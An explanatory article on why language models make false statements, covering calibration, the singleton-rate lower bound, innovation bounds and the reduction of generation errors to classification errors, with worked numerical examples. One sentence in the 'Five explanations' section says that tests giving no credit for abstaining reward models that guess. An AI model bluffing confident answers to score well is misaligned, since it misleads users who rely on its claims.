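# Why Language Models Make False Statements: Explanations from Learning Theory

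## Hallucination, language models and classification error: the background

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of what they write about well-known subjects is true, but they also produce false statements that read like the true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023 several theorists have tried to explain hallucinations with learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn when its data, model and computation are limited.

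### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. The word "plausible" excludes gibberish, which misleads nobody. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a page for general readers, defines hallucination in nearly the same terms. Some definitions are wider. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture, counts any false information that a language model outputs.

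In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, admitted that it had cited non-existent cases in the High Court during an extradition appeal. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the Service told the judge that generative AI may have been the immediate source of the cases, and blamed the error on a human failure to check them.

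Much smaller questions produce the same behaviour. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the central paper in this literature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained (gave a response such as "I don't know" that makes no factual claim).

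Some hallucinations contradict the prompt, the text that a user gives to the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint of the same work. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the prompt shows that there is only one. Other hallucinations contradict facts about the world that the prompt doesn't contain. When they asked the same model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. His birthday is in autumn.

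The preprint calls these *intrinsic* (contradicting the prompt) and *extrinsic* (contradicting the training data or the world), but usage varies. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) defines both relative to the supplied context. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the context, and an extrinsic one makes a claim that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the context.

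Because of this distinction, Kalai and Vempala (2024) confine their theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to claims about the world. They see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since one could check the output against the document and discard the mistakes. The later work by Kalai and colleagues covers any set of errors, including miscounted letters.

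### A language model as a probability distribution

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution p̂ ("p-hat") over a set of texts. Each text x receives a probability p̂(x), and the probabilities add up to 1. No computer stores that list. The software works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("DEEPSEEK" might split into D, EEP, SEE and K), and computes how probable each token is given the ones before it. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole text:

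p̂(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p̂(x₁) × p̂(x₂ | x₁) × … × p̂(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. Multiplying next-token probabilities gives a distribution over whole texts, and any such distribution can be broken down into next-token probabilities, so a program that predicts text is also a program that generates it. Kalai and Vempala point out that prediction and generation nevertheless have different aims. Their example is a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that composes whole sentences of this sort will nearly always write something false, even if each word was a sensible prediction.

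The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's numerical parameters to predict a huge body of text. The quantity that they minimise is the *cross-entropy loss*. If p is the distribution from which the training texts come, the loss is

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

which is the average, over texts from p, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave them. A text that the model considered likely costs little, and one that it considered nearly impossible costs a great deal.

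Suppose that in the training text "sandwich" follows "tuna" 70% of the time and "salad" follows it 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 on that word, using natural logarithms. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. A model that puts 0.99 on "sandwich" and 0.01 on "salad" has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 each time "salad" appears, and a model that rules "salad" out entirely has an infinite loss. The loss is lowest at 0.7 and 0.3, and in general it is lowest when p̂ equals p. Cross-entropy therefore measures how well the model matches the frequencies of text, and truth affects the loss only by affecting what the texts say.

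Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives, whether or not that answers a question. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. Horokh and Rizzo list reducing hallucinations among the important goals of this stage. The public mostly uses post-trained models, but a theorem about models that minimise cross-entropy strictly applies only to base models. An account of the false statements that users see therefore has to explain why pretraining produces errors and why post-training fails to remove them.

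### Calibration and the weather forecaster

Several of the theorems depend on *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities that a model assigns and the frequencies in the data. The standard example, given by the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1982, is a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a "30% chance of rain". A single such day can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, but rain on sixty out of a hundred of them would show that the forecaster is not.

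Calibration can be defined more or less strictly. In the Methods of the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues start with a minimal requirement that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. A stricter definition also requires a match on the days when the forecast exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Dawid required a match at every forecast level separately. Even his version is easy to satisfy, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets it, although that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster with perfect foresight is also calibrated.

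For a language model, the forecasts are the probabilities it gives to texts or facts, and each theorem has its own precise version of the comparison. The choice of unit matters because a model can be calibrated word by word and still write mostly gibberish, as Kalai and Vempala note of the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two. Their own definition therefore compares probabilities of facts.

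Cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration. The model that put 0.99 on "sandwich" was overconfident, and moving its probabilities back towards the true frequencies lowered its loss. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, provide some direct evidence. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibrated after it. But these measurements concern calibration over a choice among four letters, which is a different property from calibration over facts in free text.

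Calibration can lead to false statements because a language model that draws one text from its distribution usually asserts one outcome flatly, whereas a forecaster can give a probability such as "30%". Suppose it rains on a random 30% of days, and a forecaster announces "rain" on a random 30% of mornings and "dry" on the others. The announcements match the frequency of rain but are wrong 42% of the time. Always announcing "dry" would be wrong only 30% of the time, but would no longer match that frequency.

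### Classification and three sources of error

The other tool is *binary classification*, the task of sorting things into two classes. A learning program receives labeled examples and has to find a rule that labels new ones correctly. Here the classes are valid texts (+) and errors (−). Kalai and colleagues give "Greetings. How can I help?" as a valid example and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error.

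A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is an error that it accepts as valid, and a *false negative* is a valid text that it rejects. The *misclassification rate* counts both:

misclassification rate = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

where g(x) is the classifier's label, f(x) is the correct one, and D is the distribution from which the test examples come. Say that a classifier faces 500 valid texts and 500 errors, rejects 10 of the former and accepts 40 of the latter. It has made 50 mistakes in 1,000, a rate of 5%. On a mix of 900 valid texts and 100 errors the same classifier would make about 26 mistakes, or 2.6%. A misclassification rate thus means little without the mix of examples behind it, which will matter when a theorem uses a language model as a classifier in the so-called Is-It-Valid problem.

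Learning theory explains why classifiers fail by splitting their error into parts, as a small geometric example shows. Points land evenly on a round board of radius 1. A circle of radius 0.71 around the board's centre covers half of the board, and points are labelled + inside the circle and − outside it. The learning program is given some labelled points but not the circle, and it may only draw a straight line and label one side + and the other −.

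The best straight line cuts a slice off the edge of the board, labels the slice − and everything else +, and still gets 39% of points wrong, compared with 50% for labelling the whole board +. This is *approximation error*, error that remains because no model in the chosen family can represent the right answer. A million more points would not reduce it, but changing the family to include circles would reduce it to zero. Kalai and colleagues use the same picture, a straight line laid across a circular region, to illustrate a language model that miscounts letters.

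Suppose the program can now draw circles but has only ten points. Many different circles will separate those ten correctly, and the data don't show which is the true one. Whichever circle the program picks, it will mislabel points that fall between that circle and the real boundary. This is *estimation error*, which comes from having too little training data to determine the answer and shrinks as more points are added.

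Finally, suppose the labeler flips each label with a probability of 5%. Even the true circle will then fail to match 5% of the labels on new points, and a point's position doesn't show whether its label was flipped. This is called *irreducible noise* because no model or amount of data can remove it.

The parts add up:

error = noise + (best in family − noise) + (fitted model − best in family)

The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write opt(𝒢) for the lowest error that any member of a family 𝒢 can reach. With 5% of the labels flipped, the best straight line on the board disagrees with about 40% of them. If a line fitted to a few dozen points disagrees with 44%, 5 percentage points of that are noise, 35 are approximation error and 4 are estimation error. A richer family of models can reduce approximation error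 but increase estimation error, because finding its best member usually takes more data. The Nature article discusses only estimation and approximation error, because its theorems assume that the training data contain no noise.

### Lower bounds, and why the data are error-free

That assumption makes sense, even though real training text contains many errors, because the theorem is a *lower bound*, a proof that some quantity cannot fall below a certain value. On the board, 39% is a lower bound on the misclassification rate of every straight line, however the line is chosen. The actual rate may be far higher. A lower bound can also be correct but useless, such as a proof that an error rate is at least zero.

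Lower bounds on hallucination are not trivial to prove, because some language models never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and one that recites random passages from an error-free training set. A model with p̂ exactly equal to p would not err either, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The first two do not match the distribution of text, which is the goal of pretraining. A useful theorem therefore needs a condition that accounts for such models, and in most of this work the condition is calibration.

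Everyone agrees that a model trained on falsehoods will repeat some of them. According to Horokh and Rizzo, the purpose of assuming clean training data is to show that noise in the data is not the only source of hallucinations. If errors arise even from a flawless training set, cleaning up the data cannot eliminate them. Kalai and Vempala compare the assumption to classification theory, where researchers prove that a problem is hard even without noise but design algorithms to tolerate noise.

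Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to produce still higher error rates, which would mean the bounds carry over to real training sets. The theorems don't cover this, but the expectation is reasonable, because a model that perfectly matched text in which 3% of documents were false would itself write false documents 3% of the time.

### Five explanations

Theorists trace false statements to different points in a model's training. A calibrated base model will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at roughly the rate at which facts appear only once in its training data, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing. Generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors, so whatever makes a classifier fail will also make a language model write errors. A model that can retain only a limited number of bits about each fact will confuse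 some true statements with false ones, even if its training data contained every fact. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess, and developers who train and select models by those tests preserve the guessing. Graders, whether people, programs or other models, sometimes mark false answers as correct, and training on their marks makes those answers more likely.

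## The argument from facts seen only once

In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala posted a proof that a calibrated language model will make a certain kind of false statement even if its training data contain no errors. They published it in 2024 at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. Training text covers only some of the facts that its source could have produced. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the uncovered facts have in the source. But nothing in the data shows which unseen statements are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives a rough estimate of the uncovered facts' total probability.

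### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The theorem concerns facts that Kalai and Vempala call *arbitrary*, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule. What a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. If no training document mentions the lunch, a model can't work it out from the rest of the data. *Systematic* facts follow from rules. Perhaps nobody had ever written down that 572 is less than 120,523, but anyone who can compare numbers can tell that it is true. Some facts about lunch are systematic too. Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the habit.

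Kalai and Vempala start with a large set of plausible statements of some arbitrary kind, which they call factoids. A source, such as the web, produces documents that each contain at most one factoid, and never a false one. Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the source contains statement y. The training data are n documents drawn independently from the source. The trained model produces statement y, in any wording, with probability p̂(y), and its hallucination rate is the total probability it gives to false statements. A statement counts as true if the source has any chance of producing it, and as false otherwise. They adopt this convention for simplicity and note that dropping it would not change the results.

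Kalai and Vempala also treat the world as random, first drawing a world and then drawing the training data from it. They do this because, for any fixed world, some program would by luck output that world's facts perfectly without using its training data, and a useful theorem has to exclude such luck. When the world is random, many different worlds could have produced the same training data, and the program has to handle all of them.

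Two assumptions restrict the random world. The first, *sparsity*, is that false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least eˢ, where s is large. This is easy to accept for citations, since one can invent far more plausible papers than exist. The second, *regularity*, is that to someone who has read all the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source. Regularity holds exactly if the true statements are chosen at random and then which of them are common and which are rare is also decided at random, but it may not hold for real facts.

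### Missing mass, counted by hand

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is absent from the training data. Calculating it directly requires knowing the source, but the *Good-Turing estimate* is a good estimate of it. This is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper about counting species, and credited it to Alan Turing. For training data, this share is the *singleton rate*, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate.

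Suppose that the training data consist of ten documents, which mention six lunches:

| Lunch | Number of documents |
|---|---|
| Ana had soup on Monday | 3 |
| Ben had salad on Monday | 2 |
| Chloe had noodles on Tuesday | 2 |
| Dev had tacos on Tuesday | 1 |
| Ella had pie on Wednesday | 1 |
| Farid had rice on Friday | 1 |

Three lunches appear only once, so the singleton rate is 3/10, or 30%. The denominator is the number of documents, not the number of different lunches. We therefore estimate that about 30% of further documents from this source would mention a lunch that is not in the table.

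We can see why this works by setting aside each document in turn and checking whether the other nine mention its lunch. They do for all but three of the ten documents, Dev's, Ella's and Farid's. So 30% of these documents were new relative to the rest, and the next one should be new about as often. More exactly, the expected singleton rate among n documents equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 documents, and one further document lowers the expected missing mass by at most 1/n.

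An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular case. The supplement to the Nature article by Kalai and colleagues gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − γ for any source, however uneven its frequencies:

|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

At 99% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.006 for a million documents. It is greater than 1 for ten documents, so the table above guarantees nothing in that case.

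Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts may appear only once even in a training set as large as the web, partly because developers try to remove duplicates. They add that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears once no matter how large the dataset grows. The notes of a public meeting, for instance, may contain dull facts that nobody repeats. They imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches might appear only once, but they did not measure this.

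### Calibration over facts

To compare a model's probabilities for facts with the frequencies in the source, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every such group B, that probability equals the average frequency of the group's statements in the source:

p̂(y) = p(B)/|B| for every statement y in B

Suppose 4% of the source's documents mention that Gita had rice on Thursday, and none mention that she had soup, pie or tacos. A model that gives each of the four statements a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, because their average frequency is 1%. But three quarters of its statements about Gita's lunch are false. A model that gives 4% to rice and nothing to the others is also calibrated, and makes no mistakes. If the training data never mention Gita's lunch, a learning program has no basis for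 choosing the second model, or for choosing rice over tacos.

*Miscalibration* measures how far a model falls short of this, as the share of the model's probability that would have to move for every statement to match its group's average. A real model may give every statement a slightly different probability, so Kalai and Vempala sort the statements by probability into bins that each hold about the same share of the model's output, and take averages within each bin.

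Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, but a low loss does not by itself imply that a model hallucinates. An appendix to the preprint by Kalai and Vempala shows this with an example. Suppose an ordinary language model is changed so that it writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before the rest of the time. It now hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its loss on each document rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is small compared with the total loss on a long document. The changed model therefore has nearly the same loss as the original, even though it is badly miscalibrated.

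Kalai and Vempala concede that their kind of calibration is computationally intractable to measure for many models. The nearest evidence comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question in four datasets, used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, and checked whether the share of samples in the largest group matched how often that answer was right. Base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

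Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this calibration comes from pretraining, because overconfidence in an answer raises the cross-entropy loss just as overconfidence in a single word does. This makes the theorem's premise more believable for base models, but Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in answers to questions, while the theorem concerns how often a model brings up each fact unprompted.

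### The bound

For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random world and the training data, Kalai and Vempala prove that

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The third term on the right depends on sparsity and the fourth on the size of the sample. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. The sparsity term is then 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, and the sampling term is about 6.2/√n, which the published paper rounds up to 7/√n. (Its introduction also mentions a constant of 60, but the theorem itself gives 300.)

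Take training data with one million mentions of facts, 200,000 of which are singletons. The singleton rate is 0.2. Let miscalibration be 0.02. The sampling term is 7/√1,000,000, or 0.007. If there are a million false statements for each true one, the sparsity term is 0.0003. The hallucination rate is therefore at least

0.2 − 0.02 − 0.007 − 0.0003 = 0.1727

or about 17%, although every training document was true.

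The sparsity term is negligible here only because there are so many false statements. With a thousand false statements for each true one, the term would be 0.3 and the bound would fall below zero. For birthdays the term is 0.82, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at 99% confidence this theorem guarantees nothing about them. Kalai and colleagues' later theorem, which extends the argument to prompts and abstention, replaces the sparsity term with a much smaller one.

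The bound also holds for several kinds of facts at once, each with its own singleton rate and miscalibration. A model could have a high minimum error rate for facts about lunches and no minimum for citations.

### How the proof works

The proof follows probability from the source to the model's false statements, and each step loses a little of it.

The argument begins with the Good-Turing estimate. In the example, the singleton rate is 20%, so after subtracting the sampling term, unseen facts make up at least 19.3% of what the source produces.

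If the model gave unseen statements the same total probability as the source does, they would make up 19.3% of its output. A calibrated model can give them less, because a group of statements with equal probability may contain both seen and unseen ones, and averaging within the group can shift probability from the unseen statements to the seen ones. The expected shift is at most e⁻ˢ, because unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones and, by regularity, none of them can be expected to be especially common. Subtracting miscalibration leaves about 17.3% of the model's output on unseen statements.

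The last step shows that almost none of this output is true. The world comes first and the training data second, but the mathematics is the same if the training data are drawn first and the truth about everything else is then drawn from the worlds that fit those data. The model depends only on the training data, so its probabilities are already fixed when the truth about the unseen statements is drawn. By regularity, each unseen statement has the same chance of being true, and by sparsity that chance is at most e⁻ˢ. So however the model spreads its probability over unseen statements, the expected part that falls on true ones is at most e⁻ˢ.

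The two losses add up to at most 2e⁻ˢ on average. Kalai and Vempala turn this average into a high-probability bound using Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. They allow a failure probability of 2δ/3 for this step, which produces the term 3e⁻ˢ/δ, and keep the remaining δ/3 for the Good-Turing estimate.

The proof does not refer to neural networks or to how the model was trained. The same bound would apply to a larger network, or to one trained with a better optimiser, provided that the model remained calibrated.

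### A matching upper bound

Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that hallucinates at no more than the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum well above that rate. The model memorises its training facts. It produces an unseen statement, chosen uniformly at random, with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise produces a memorised fact, also chosen uniformly at random.

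Trained on the ten documents about lunches, this model would make up a lunch 30% of the time and repeat one of the six known lunches 70% of the time. With the million mentions from the earlier example, it would hallucinate at most 20% of the time, and its miscalibration would be below 0.008 with 99% confidence. It would be useless as a language model, and the authors also call it inefficient. They use it only to show that the bound is nearly as high as it can be.

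The singleton rate is roughly the lowest hallucination rate that a learning program can guarantee while staying calibrated, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate. A poor model can do much worse and still be calibrated. For example, a model that picks uniformly among all statements, seen or unseen, is perfectly calibrated, but nearly everything it generates is false.

### What the theorem does not imply

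Kalai and Vempala say their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. It applies to pretrained models that stay calibrated, and developers already use post-training to reduce hallucinations, which makes the models somewhat less calibrated.

The theorem also gives no statistical reason for mistakes in arithmetic. A model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can produce endless true inequalities that were never in its data. When a model gets one wrong, people often call it a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

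The argument also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times. These include invented citations, which were among the most notorious hallucinations when the paper came out. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Few citations therefore appear only once in the training data, and the theorem sets little or no minimum for the rate at which a model invents them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent citations because their capacity is limited and their parameters have to store much besides titles. They add that looking up references in a database could help even if the database contained only the training data.

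Finally, the theorem describes a model that writes without a prompt. In their preprint, Kalai and Vempala observe that prompts could raise or lower the hallucination rate. If the prompts contain all the facts and the model only has to finish the document, it need not hallucinate. A prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true completion, and a model that continues it in the expected style will make something up.

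### Whether giving up calibration helps

The theorem assumes calibration, so a developer might hope to escape it by making a model miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how much this can help. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. If the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation, so the hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate. Surprisingly, the hallucination rate also can't be much lower than the innovation rate.

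Let K be the largest number of true statements that the world can contain and |U| the number of unseen statements. Assuming sparsity and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, Das and Srivastava prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

for any δ between K/|U| and 1. Calibration does not appear in this formula. The proof needs little more than the last step of Kalai and Vempala's. At most K of the unseen statements are true and all have the same chance, so each is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. On average, then, no more than that fraction of the model's new statements can be true, whichever ones it favours. Markov's inequality does the rest.

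For example, suppose there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen statements. With 99% confidence, a model that makes statements outside its training data 5% of the time will hallucinate at least 4.9995% of the time, so almost all of its new statements are false.

Giving up calibration reduces hallucination only by making the model produce fewer new statements. The calibrated model in the earlier example had to devote about 17% of its output to unseen statements. A model that gave familiar facts more probability than their frequencies justified might devote only 2%, and would hallucinate about 2% of the time. To avoid hallucinating entirely, it would have to state only facts from its training data. It could still abstain, because Kalai and Vempala treat a document without a factual claim as an "empty" fact that is always true.

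Das and Srivastava's innovation bound also doesn't weaken as the training set grows. Kalai and Vempala's main bound requires both parts of regularity, equal chances of truth and equal expected frequencies. With only the first, their sparsity term is multiplied by n, the size of the training set, so the bound becomes useless once the training set is large enough, which leaves open whether enough data would solve the problem. The innovation bound requires only equal chances of truth and doesn't contain n. More data may lead a model to innovate less, by reducing the missing mass, but the new statements it does make are no more likely to be true.

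A second theorem in the same paper gives a guarantee with higher confidence. Its proof covers two kinds of model. If a model spreads its output over many new statements, the few true ones can make up only a small part of it. If it concentrates on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false. The guarantee is weak, however, because it only shows that the hallucination rate is at least 1/(K + 1) times the innovation rate, which is about a millionth of the innovation rate when there are a million true statements.

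To test the idea on text, Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They counted a new output as a hallucination if a person or another language model judged that it could not be a review. The hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate for every judge. But the experiment provides little evidence about false statements. The judges were asked whether a text resembled a review, not whether it was true, so a new, fluent review would have passed even if it was entirely false.

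### When unseen truths look different from falsehoods

Both theorems assume that unseen truths look no different from unseen falsehoods. This is much stronger than assuming only that the data are incomplete.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that if the assumption held for all statements, no learning algorithm could make discoveries. Its expected probability of stating an unseen truth would be about e⁻ˢ, which is practically zero. Yet AI models have contributed to discoveries, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Kalai and Vempala's bound therefore can't be applied to everything a model says, though this doesn't refute their work, which excluded systematic facts.

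Some exceptions are mild. Once the data show that Ana had soup on Monday, every other statement about her lunch that day is false, so the unseen statements are no longer equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a number r. The most likely unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and a similar limit applies to expected frequencies. The sparsity term then grows by a factor of r. If r were 100 in the example with a million mentions, the term would rise from 0.0003 to 0.03, and the minimum hallucination rate would fall from about 17% to about 14%. The innovation bound weakens in the same way. When there are enough false statements, both results remain useful even if some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others.

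Nationality violates the assumption more seriously, because a person's name carries information about it. The method in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a language model recall famous people with the same name, then combines their nationalities into a prediction. It was right 81.7% of the time across 99 countries, compared with about 1% for picking a country at random. If this accuracy carried over to people absent from the training data, a model that guessed their nationalities would be wrong about 18% of the time rather than nearly always. A name is much less informative about a person's birthday, so guesses about two facts missing from the data can differ greatly in how often they are false, even when both facts concern the same obscure person.

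Uzunoglu and colleagues describe such cases by dividing unseen statements into two groups. The original assumption holds for most of them. The others form a *frontier* of candidates that the data make plausible but do not settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The ratio of the expected number of true statements a model produces on the frontier to the expected number of false ones then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, the model makes on average one discovery per hallucination if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and four if every candidate has an 80% chance.

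In the earlier example, about 17.3% of the model's output consisted of unseen statements. To apply this framework, suppose that half of these fall on the frontier and that half of the frontier statements the model picks are true. A quarter of its new statements are then true, and its expected hallucination rate is about 13%. The number of facts that appear once still indicates how much a calibrated model will say beyond its data, but it no longer determines how much of that will be false. That depends on how much the seen facts reveal about the unseen ones, which this count cannot measure.

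A model can make new statements without any errors if the true statements follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose that the true statements are all the whole numbers from 1 up to some unknown limit, and that the training data contain 3, 7 and 12. Then 5 must also be true, although it isn't in the data. A model that picks numbers from 1 to 12 innovates often and never hallucinates. This works only if the pattern is built into the model in advance, because the three numbers alone don't rule out that they are the only true ones.

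Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove both halves of this in general in *No Free Lunch*. Their positive result assumes that the set of truths belongs to a known family of sets with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of statements that sets in the family can divide into true and false in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for sets of the form "all numbers up to a limit", because no such set contains 7 but leaves out 3. Under this assumption, a learning program given enough true examples can produce a model that goes beyond its training data with as low a hallucination rate as one likes. But the program must be free to output any distribution, not just one from a prescribed set of models.

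Their negative result concerns a program that lacks such knowledge and has to choose between two models. One model writes only statements from a set A, and the other writes only statements from a set B. In one possible world, everything in A is true, along with a small fraction of the statements in B. In another, the roles are reversed. The training data look the same in both worlds, with equal numbers of examples from A and B, so the program has no basis for its choice. If it chooses wrongly, almost everything its model writes is false, even though all the training data were true and the other model would have made no mistakes.

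How often a model must err when it goes beyond its data therefore depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala compare an invented book title with an inequality that nobody has written down. People know that they can produce such an inequality by following a rule but can't produce a book title that way, which is presumably how they avoid making up titles. Kalai and Vempala think language models could conceivably represent the same distinction. Such a model could generate new statements only where rules apply.

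## Generating a false statement as a classification error

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only facts that follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues later proved a theorem that covers any kind of error, from a wrong birthday to a misspelled greeting. The proof relies on the fact that any language model can be used as a classifier, with the probability it gives a text serving as a test of whether the text is valid. According to the theorem, a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as this classifier mislabels texts.

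### The Is-It-Valid problem

The theorem starts with a finite set of plausible texts, which can be divided in any way into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For hallucinations, E contains every text with at least one falsehood, so a biography with a single wrong date counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues leave E abstract to avoid disputes about what a hallucination is, just as learning theorists study classifiers for pictures of cats and dogs without deciding what to call a picture that shows both. The training texts come from a source p that never produces errors.

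In a simple example, 1,000 people each have one birthday in a 365-day year. Each possible text pairs one person with one date, so there are 365,000 texts, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. "I don't know" is not a possible text. The source mentions everyone equally often and always gives the correct date, but the training data cover only 800 of the people. The trained model also mentions all 1,000 people equally often, giving the correct date for those 800 and a uniformly random date for the other 200. The fraction of its texts that are false is therefore 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.1995.

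The *Is-It-Valid problem* is the task of labelling a text as valid (+) or as an error (−). Half of the test examples are texts from the source, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The probability of a text x in the test is therefore

D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is valid, and 1/(2|E|) if x is an error,

where |E| is the number of errors. With this mix, a classifier that rejects everything is wrong exactly half the time, which is no better than flipping a coin.

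To use a language model as a classifier, one labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of errors, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The classifier is needed only to prove the theorem.

In the example, the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each of the 800 birthdays it has learned a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold. Every statement about the other 200 people gets 1/1,000 × 1/365, or 1/365,000, which is just below it. So the classifier accepts those 800 birthdays and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 200 true birthdays it rejects. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.1.

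### The theorem

Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv the misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid problem. Let T be the set of texts that the model places above the threshold. For any error-free source and any language model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

The last term, δ, is a *calibration gap*. It compares how often the model generates texts from T with how often the source does. In the example, T contains the 800 known birthdays, which make up 80% of the model's output and 80% of the source's, so δ is zero. The ratio of valid texts to errors is 1,000/364,000, or 0.0027. The theorem therefore gives

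err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 0.0027 − 0 = 0.1973

which is very close to the true error rate of 0.1995.

The factor of 2 compensates for the test mix, which gives valid texts half the weight they have in the source. No larger factor would work in general. For example, if a model picks uniformly among all 365,000 texts, its classifier rejects everything and has a misclassification rate of one half. The bound and the true error rate are then both 0.9973 to four decimal places.

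This theorem is an inequality that holds for each individual source and model, whereas Kalai and Vempala's result assumes a randomly drawn world and has some chance of failing. It still holds if the model writes gibberish, as long as gibberish counts towards the model's error rate and never appears in the test.

### The proof

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier accepts every text, so its only mistakes there are the errors it accepts. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is twice its share of the test. Adding these up, the model's total probability of generating the accepted errors is at least twice their combined share of the test.

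The classifier rejects every text at or below the threshold, so its mistakes there are the valid texts. Let B be the set of all texts it rejects. The source produces only valid texts, which have half the weight in the test, so the false negative rate is p(B)/2. Twice this rate is p(B), so the proof has to show that the model generates errors from B with probability nearly p(B).

The model's total output from B is at least p(B) − δ. (The gap is the same for B as for T, because each distribution adds up to 1 over the two sets.) Some of this output may be valid, but not much. There are at most |V| valid texts in B and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output from B consists of errors:

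p̂(errors in B) ≥ p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|

Adding the errors from above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

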